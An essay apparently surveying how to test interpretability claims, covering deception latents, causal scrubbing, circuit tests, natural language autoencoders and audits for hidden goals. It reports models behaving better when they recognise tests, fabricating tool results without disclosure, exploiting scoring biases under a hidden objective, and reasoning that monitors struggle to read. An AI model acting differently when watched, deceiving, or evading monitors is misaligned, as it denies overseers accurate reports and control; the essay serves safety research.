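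The list also includes practical uses, such as editing a model's behavior, and tests on networks whose algorithms are known. Sharkey and colleagues set the highest standard for practical uses. They say an interpretability tool should compete with the best alternatives on tasks that nobody chose to favor it. In early 2025, they found that the tools had not been consistently useful in such comparisons. Performing better than the alternatives would show that a tool is worth using, but its description of the model could still be partly false in ways that don't affect the task.

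They also recommend checking a description with a different method from the one that produced it, and treat a disagreement between the two as refuting the hypothesis. This is too strict when the two methods test different claims. For example, the neuron that adds "John" to a model's output fires on unrelated texts, so descriptions of its inputs and its effect could differ and both be right.

### A latent labeled "deception"

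Suppose a company wants to monitor a chatbot for deception. A researcher finds a latent whose top examples are mostly lies and labels it "deception". In a test, it fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of others. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, the share of transcripts activating the latent that are actually deceptive is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.001}{0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 0.043$$

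or about 4.3%. As with automatic descriptions graded on balanced samples, a small error rate on common texts outweighs a high success rate on rare ones. The low figure limits the latent's use as an alarm, and it also casts doubt on the label. Something other than deception is present in nearly 96% of the transcripts on which the latent fires, and the researcher doesn't yet know what it is.

A careful test could follow these steps:

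1. State the claim and its scope, including the model, the layer, the kind of text, and whether the claim is about firing, use or a unit of computation.
2. List rival explanations that fit the same evidence.
3. Write down predictions on which the claim and its rivals differ, before looking at the results.
4. Test them on inputs that played no part in finding or naming the latent, including some on which it should stay silent.
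5. Run the same analysis on null models, which lack the structure in question.
6. Intervene on the latent.
7. Check the result with an independent method.
8. Report the uncertainty and the failures.

Here the claim might be that, in customer-service conversations in English, the latent fires when the assistant deliberately misleads a user. There are at least three rivals. The latent could respond to the topic of lying, and so fire on fiction about liars and news about fraud. It could respond to any false statement, including an honest mistake. Or it could respond to instructions to conceal something, if the researcher produced the deceptive transcripts by telling the model to hide a fact. Four kinds of transcript separate these explanations:

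| Transcript | Deliberate deception | Topic of lying | Any falsehood | Instruction to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a refund status, unprompted | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| It accurately summarizes a novel about a con artist | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| It gets a date wrong by mistake | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| It openly declines to reveal a password it was told to protect | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

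The first kind is the hardest to collect, because the researcher has to know that a false statement was not a mistake. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) obtained similar cases by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that depended on a broken tool. They kept the runs in which the model made up a result without disclosing it. Nobody had told the model to lie, so a latent for instructions to conceal should not activate on these runs.

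The null models matter because the researcher chose this latent from a large dictionary. If there are 30,000 latents and each useless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test, about 30 will pass by luck. One safeguard is to shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" and repeat the search, including the choice of the best latent. Another is to see how well a simple classifier does with only the words of the transcript. If it separates the two groups equally well, the 90% and 2% may reflect vocabulary.

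To intervene, the researcher could set the latent to zero in the tasks with a broken tool. The model should then disclose the failure more often if it uses the latent to deceive, and as often as before if the latent only tracks the topic of lying. The researcher could also change the activations by the same amount along random directions to check whether any disturbance has this effect. Backup components and abnormal activations can still make the results misleading, so the researcher also needs a method that doesn't rely on this latent, such as a probe trained on separate transcripts.

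Sample size also matters. If the original test used 200 honest transcripts and the latent fired on 4, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if the 90% figure were exact, the share of alarms that are real would then range from about 14% down to 2%. If the latent also fires on the novel about the con artist, the researcher should change the label and test the new one on fresh transcripts, because the old ones influenced it.

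### Causal scrubbing

Several methods formalize parts of this procedure. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis specifies which activations an experimenter can replace without affecting the network's behavior. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents the method as a way to score hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

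Suppose the hypothesis is that one component tells later layers only whether a text is in French, and that a second component is irrelevant. The experimenter runs the model on a French text, but replaces the first component's activation with its activation on another French text, chosen at random. The second component's activation can come from any text at all. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict the next token about as well as before. A common score is the fraction of the loss recovered:

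$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the permitted replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when the replacements ignore the hypothesis and come from unrelated texts. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 6.0, the hypothesis recovers 90% of the loss. Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another network classifies sequences of parentheses.

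This is stricter than a single ablation because it tests everything that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. If the first component also carried the topic of the text, swapping in a French text on another topic could raise the loss. But a hypothesis can score well by permitting very few swaps. For example, the hypothesis that every component carries all the information in the text permits swaps only from an identical text, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. The score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how specific the hypothesis is.

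### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three strict tests for claims that a circuit performs a task:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In their experiments, the circuit had to score higher on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Otherwise, information about the task remains outside the circuit.
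- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, remove connections from those paths, and record how much its scores change. Removing a real connection should have a larger effect than removing most of these irrelevant ones.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from programs compiled with Tracr, so their structure was known in advance. Two came from small transformers, one that continued repeated patterns and one that predicted variable names in Python documentation. The last two came from GPT-2 Small. One performs the task with Mary and John, and the other completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

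| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated patterns | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behavior more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, without making either less faithful to the model. These results are good evidence that the circuits contain important parts, but not that they are the whole mechanism with nothing superfluous.

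A circuit passes each of the three tests when the data don't show a violation, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass, while one that was slightly worse on every input would fail.

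The choice of ablation also matters. When the experimenters replaced activations with ones from an altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit's quality.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

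In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues extend this kind of testing to probes, dictionaries and other methods. They treat an explanation as a simplified model that a researcher estimates from a limited number of observations. The researcher has to choose the questions *q* that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation to consider, and a measure of error *D*. The quality of an explanation *e* is its average error,

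$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(N(q),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $N(q)$ is the network's real answer to a question and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. A question might be how the output would change if somebody set a particular activation to zero. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme, with swaps as the questions and wrong predictions as the errors.

The framework separates four kinds of failure, all of which could affect the deception latent:

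- **Estimation error** comes from limited data, random seeds or uncorrected searches. Four false alarms in 200 transcripts give only a rough rate.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Deception might need several directions, so no single latent would do.
- **Non-identifiability** means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. "Deception" and "topic of lying" might agree on every transcript in the sample.
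- **A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when a researcher measures when the latent fires and reports that the model uses it to deceive.

The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. More transcripts reduce estimation error but can't separate two explanations that make the same predictions about every transcript of that kind. To separate them, the researcher needs to ask different questions, for example by using the novel about the con artist or a targeted intervention. Asking fewer questions can't help, because every explanation that answered the full set perfectly would also answer the smaller set perfectly, and other explanations might too.

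Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the remaining error, the uncertainty and every explanation the evidence leaves open. They also call for comparisons with null models suited to the claim. A network with random weights shows what the architecture and text can produce without training, while a partly trained one helps show when a result emerged during training. Twenty null runs are enough for a simple test at the usual 5% level, because if the real result beats all of them, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

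They exempt exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. They also concede that researchers can still choose questions that favor their preferred explanation. The framework only requires researchers to disclose this choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### Saying what the evidence supports

The wording of a claim can also go beyond the evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Associational* claims are about what occurs together, *interventional* claims are about what happens when somebody changes something, and *counterfactual* claims are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

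The main example is refusal. If a classifier can predict from an activation whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that activation. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

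In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. Typical examples of such wording were "encodes" and "the circuit". The study mapped common verbs to levels of the scale, but another reader might map them differently. The researchers attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

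They recommend that a claim name the quantity it concerns, the interventions that support it and the alternatives that the evidence can't rule out. For the deception latent, a claim might read: "Setting this latent to zero made the model disclose a broken tool more often in these clerical tasks. The tests do not distinguish a representation of deception from a representation of having no valid result." This is less striking than "we found the deception feature", but another researcher would know which experiment to repeat and which alternative to test next.

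Counterfactual claims are easier to check in a neural network than in medicine, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The result still depends on what the researcher holds fixed, such as the attention patterns, and applies only to that prompt. A broader claim requires evidence that the intervention has the same effect on other prompts.

### Turning activations into text

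Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) are hard to test this way because they produce interpretations in fluent prose. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described NLAs for three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* predicts the activation from this text alone.

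Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. Joint training then rewarded the verbalizer for text *z* that gave a small error,

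$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where *h* is the activation and $R(z)$ its reconstruction. A further penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style of writing. The explained variance rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs.

The reconstruction error can be low even when the text is false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "rain" for every activation from a text about cats and "snow" for every one from a text about dogs. The reconstructor could learn to turn "rain" into the cat activation and "snow" into the dog activation, and the error could be low although every description was false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

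Experiments suggest that an NLA can explain much of the variance even when few of its statements are plausible. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately implausible summaries. It eventually explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its statements were plausible. In the normal NLA, joint training lowered the share of plausible statements from 21% to 7.6%.

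Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a released NLA for the same model by replacing specific claims in its text with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed much information that was known to be present, but it suggests that the general theme of the text matters far more than its details. In artificial tasks with known answers, Dingeto also found private codes like "rain" and "snow" in all five runs of standard training. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer mostly could not use these codes.

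Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. This is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true, because translating a false statement preserves its meaning too.

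### What the explanations get wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. One explanation of an activation from a poem about a carrot quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Removing a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

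In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the errors in explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the statements in the explanations. Yet a language model given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. In one example, the source sentence gave the real name of a person with a stage name. The explanation correctly conveyed that the sentence was about the person's real name, but it gave several made-up names.

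Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common in three open models as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, so both results may hold, but neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

Both sets of figures concern claims that readers can check against the text. An NLA is most valuable when it describes something the text doesn't show, such as a plan or a suspicion, but nobody can measure the error rate for those claims in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises readers to look for themes rather than trust single claims, and to seek independent evidence.

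For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The prompt included the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian after researchers changed it to "champagne", which is evidence that the word wasn't the cause. The researchers suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such data. This is good corroboration because the data existed independently of the NLA and the search could have found nothing.

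### Did Claude Opus 4.6 know it was being tested?

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's explanations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

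No record exists of what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's signs of evaluation awareness rose and fell when they should. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any explanation. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

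Anthropic first compared tests with real use, and gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% for conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-actions test, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

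The researchers then steered the model toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they sampled, measured awareness rose and fell as expected. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

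Any of these predictions could have failed, but their success doesn't rule out an important rival hypothesis. The activations might indicate only that the text looks like a benchmark, and the verbalizer, a language model familiar with benchmarks, might mention a test because of that resemblance. This hypothesis also predicts higher rates on evaluations and lower rates after realistic edits. Steering only partly addresses the problem, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just detected what they added. The grader was supposed to exclude mere descriptions of a task's format, but it could judge only the wording of the explanations.

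The percentages are also hard to interpret. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned testing by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, checking 50 explanations per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts. Again assuming independence, a rate of 16% corresponds to a mention in about one explanation in 290. On the blackmail test, the measured rate of awareness was lower than the rate at which the model openly expressed it, even though the open statements should have made awareness easier to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rates are useful for comparing conditions but do not show how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test.

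The evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes carries information related to being evaluated without mentioning evaluation. The stronger claim, that the model believed it was being tested and acted on that belief, needs evidence about behavior. For instance, a researcher could suppress the information and see whether the model makes different choices in the same scenario.

### Tests with a known answer

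The hidden-objective game is a more direct check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of its scoring system, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The agent won if it found the motive that linked these habits. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

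This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the setup. The text from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive. When agents could search the early training documents, which described the biases, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The researchers had also revised the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

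Bazzani and Mossing built smaller tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of essay writers, the age of blog authors, and the period of old books. For nearly every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read an NLA's explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. The explanations therefore conveyed information that the model had extracted but could not readily report.

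In another test, a judge used the NLA's explanation to decide whether a misleading mark had caused Qwen3-8B to answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The mark pointed to a wrong option, and the researchers removed it to check whether it had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changes to the NLA's design did not help. On two other tests, performance declined with further training even as reconstruction kept improving.

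One way to reduce false claims is to reward the verbalizer for statements that a judge can confirm from the text. When this reward was applied throughout training, the explanations became vague, so it was used only for the last 50 steps. This made claims about the text more accurate, but it is not direct evidence that claims about the model's reasoning also became more accurate.

Perhaps the most demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an agent reads a transcript and estimates the probability that a claim about the effect of such a change is true. Some agents see only the transcript, while others can also use an NLA or another tool that reads activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and others ran a test of this kind and found that none of several such tools,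 including NLAs, improved on the transcript alone. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions, in which case even a perfectly accurate description of them would not help.

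## Relying on interpretations in safety decisions

People sometimes have to act on an interpretation before anyone can tell whether it is right. A company deciding whether to release a model may have a label that predicted some activations and an intervention that worked on most prompts, but no list of true features to check either against. One view is that people can trust such an interpretation if it helps them predict, detect or control the model's behavior better than simpler methods do. The other is that a safety assurance requires knowing the model's actual mechanism, because two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested case but different predictions for a new one.

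### Trust earned by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent years trying to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced a change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal for future ones. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing something more complicated only if those fail.

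Part of the reason was disappointment with existing methods. Nanda and colleagues write that dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away, that backup components make the results of interventions hard to interpret, and that most techniques struggle with long reasoning and tool use. Models had also become more interesting to study because they could now recognize when they were being tested and exploit flaws in how they were scored.

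The team had learned to distrust its scores while working on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It found designs with lower reconstruction error, but couldn't say what else the lower error implied. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did, however, help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as representations of whether the model can recall facts about a person or place. Nanda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what to study do better with a dataset built for the purpose.

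Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers didn't need a full account of how the model recognized a test.

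The transcripts show that the altered model misbehaved, whatever the direction represents. But concluding that the unaltered model would misbehave when it didn't suspect a test requires that the direction represent suspicion of a test and that the edit have no other relevant effect. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, and grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence supports that action. A good result should beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, hold across settings and random seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and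 fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. They also treat practical success as evidence for the insight itself, because an artifact of one analysis is less likely to work in a realistic setting.

Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that people investigating misconduct by models, including attacks on real computer systems, need to know why the models did it. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much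 better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second reason makes internal readings more valuable but also harder to check, since there is less written reasoning to compare them with.

These arguments are mostly about how researchers should spend their time, and none implies that a useful explanation must be true. Other researchers still pursue the older goal. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding mechanisms is far better than the field had feared, because researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that asking for practical results within ten years steers people away from deep scientific discoveries, whose uses are hard to foresee. Another participant replied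 that most progress comes from modest steps. The question of how much ambitious research to fund is separate from how far to trust an explanation that has already proved useful.

### Why usefulness may not be enough

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 test requests for help with weapons, and suppressing one direction makes it comply. The direction could represent harmful intent or only the vocabulary of weapons. If every test request contains both, the tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Showing that the direction controls refusal better than a prompt does wouldn't distinguish between them either. The difference matters when a harmful request describes a weapon in innocent language, because the model would refuse it under the first explanation and answer it under the second.

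Joshi and colleagues respond to pragmatic interpretability by asking researchers to specify when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions. They see this as a complement to practical testing.

Nanda and colleagues recognize the danger too. They describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail to detect strategic deception. They suggest continuing to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, which works to the extent that people can think of them.

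Although Orgad and colleagues emphasize practical results, they accept part of the case for studying mechanisms. They doubt that anyone can credibly say a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions, and write that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". But current methods may not meet this need. Anyone who offers a circuit as the mechanism behind a behavior should at least be able to show that another competent analyst would report much the same circuit.

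### One behavior, 7,561 claims

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit could supply part of that documentation, but Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that it is worth filing only if a second analyst with the same model and tool would file something compatible. Mahale tested this using a grid of settings in place of human analysts, with every option taken from a published implementation.

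The behavior was GPT-2 Small's choice of name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The settings covered seven decisions:

1. Which objective guides the search for a circuit.
2. How to ablate connections.
3. How to alter the prompts that supply replacement activations.
4. Which metric scores the circuit.
5. How high the score has to be.
6. Which version of the prompts to use.
7. Which random seed selects the sample of prompts.

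Before the main run, Mahale registered the plan and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

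If $n_c$ combinations lead to claim *c* and *N* is the total, the chance that two different combinations lead to different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

This came to 73.2%. The planned threshold for instability was 20%, and the maximum for nine possible claims is about 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in early layers, had a 41.1% share, and the second most common, a sparse circuit mainly in late layers, had 28.5%.

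Mahale says these two claims contradict each other. They do disagree about where the behavior comes from, but the circuits themselves could be compatible. A circuit of 10 late connections could lie entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 mostly early connections, and both could accurately describe the behavior at different levels of detail. Such differences in size also make low overlap weaker evidence of disagreement. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections, but the two nested circuits in this example would share just 0.1%.

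Comparing circuits of equal size removes this problem. Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes as a null model.

| Comparison | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, claim about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

On average, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size, so they carry real information about the model. All discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to a single claim, but so did all random circuits of those sizes, so their agreement is no evidence that the search found anything. Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of pairs of smaller, equal-sized circuits disagreed. Discovered circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections were less stable than random ones.

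No single setting explained the instability. Holding the metric constant helped most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Holding any other setting constant left at least 70% of pairs disagreeing, and holding the random seed constant made almost no difference.

The different circuits were not interchangeable. To test whether they carried out the same computation, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than their accuracy alone would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, no better than guessing between two names, and a careful analyst might never have reported them. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even though larger circuits were up to 95% accurate.

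The 73.2% doesn't estimate how often two experts would disagree, because experts tend to use familiar settings, while the grid gives every combination equal weight. The rule for minimum scores also removed far more combinations for some metrics than for others, so one metric accounts for 52% of the surviving claims instead of 25%. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The study does show that on a standard task, with a standard tool, an analyst's choices can change the reported answer from "early layers" to "late layers".

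Mahale proposes that a provider declare every defensible combination of settings, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and file a claim only if it accounts for a large enough share of the results. Even a tolerance of 20% would require a share of 80%, and the observed share was 41.1%. Regulators wouldn't need to decide which setting was correct, but they would have to watch for providers who declared only convenient ones. As with agreement between dictionaries, passing would show that a claim is stable, not that it is true.

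### Matching the evidence to the use

How much an interpretation has to get right depends on what somebody does with it.

An interpretation can often be wrong and still be useful for suggesting where to look. If checking a lead takes an hour and one lead in ten is right, researchers spend about ten hours on each real finding, which may be much less work than searching millions of training documents. The explanations that led Anthropic's researchers to mismatched translations in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 were useful in this way, because the researchers could check the data itself. The pragmatic standard is the right one for leads of this kind, so the test is whether the tool produces more good leads than prompting or a keyword search.

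An interpretation has to meet more conditions when it supports a finding that other evidence confirms. It must be more likely to appear if the finding is true than if it is false, and its errors must be independent of those in the other evidence. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that a model deleted a file to hide a mistake or by accident. An interpretation that suggests concealment in 80% of real cover-ups and 40% of accidents would raise the probability of a cover-up from 50% to 67%. But if the interpretation only reflects suspicious words in the same log that made them suspect a cover-up, they would be counting one piece of evidence twice. The log can also confirm that the model deleted the file without confirming why. Investigations of the kind Lindsey describes often depend on what a model was "thinking", which is the hardest part to corroborate.

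An alarm doesn't need the correct mechanism. A direction that merely accompanies deception can trigger a useful one, provided that the connection holds in actual use and reviewers can handle the false alarms. The main risk is that the cases in use differ from those in the test. Take a version of the lie detector that catches 90% of lies the model openly admits in its reasoning and 10% of the rest. On a benchmark made up of open admissions, it catches 90%. If only a fifth of the lies in actual use are openly admitted, it catches

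$$0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.26$$

or 26%. The developer has to measure both kinds of error again when the model or its uses change, and compare the alarm with simpler ones. An alarm that sends a transcript to a reviewer can also tolerate more errors than one that shuts a service down.

### Certifying that something is absent

An interpretation has to meet a much higher standard to show that a model lacks a dangerous property than to show that it has one. A single confirmed example can show that the property is present, but a failed search is informative only if it would probably have found the property had it been there. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda as optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

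Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit never reports a goal that isn't there. If the audit finds 30% of hidden goals, the chance that the model has one after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 0.072$$

or about 7%, which is hardly reassuring. If the audit finds 90% of them, the chance falls to about 1%. For a production model, nobody knows which figure applies. The hidden-objective game and similar exercises measure detection rates only for goals that researchers planted.

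An incomplete dictionary makes the problem worse, since the dangerous property may have no latent at all. The existing latents can then fire exactly as labeled without revealing it. High explained variance doesn't protect against this. A feature might be active on only one token in a million and, when active, account for an average activation's entire deviation from the mean. A dictionary without that feature would lose only about a millionth of the variance, so it could explain 99.99% and still miss the feature completely. Autoencoders also recover rare features least reliably, and a goal that a model acts on only under unusual conditions might well be rare.

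Real dictionaries miss far more than one rare feature. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In a reply, Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that the conversion into computing power is difficult. Bushnaq added that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and the model's loss might rise by only a fraction of a unit. Newer dictionaries may do better, but the part they fail to reconstruct is still unlabeled, so an auditor can't rule out that it contains something dangerous.

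Working with neurons would solve part of this problem, because all of a network's neurons are known and they leave no reconstruction error. The auditor would still need to know what combinations of neurons do, including on inputs nobody has tried, because a backdoor may leave no sign until its trigger appears. A complete dictionary would have the same limitation, since a latent for the trigger could stay at zero throughout the audit.

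To certify that a model lacks a dangerous behavior, an auditor would therefore need to account for everything in the model that could produce it, and show a limit on what the unexplained remainder could do across all relevant inputs. Researchers have obtained similar guarantees for some networks that multiply permutations, where every input and correct answer is known, but nobody has done so for a production model. The case for requiring the actual mechanism is strongest here, because practical success on known cases doesn't establish what the model will do on unknown ones.

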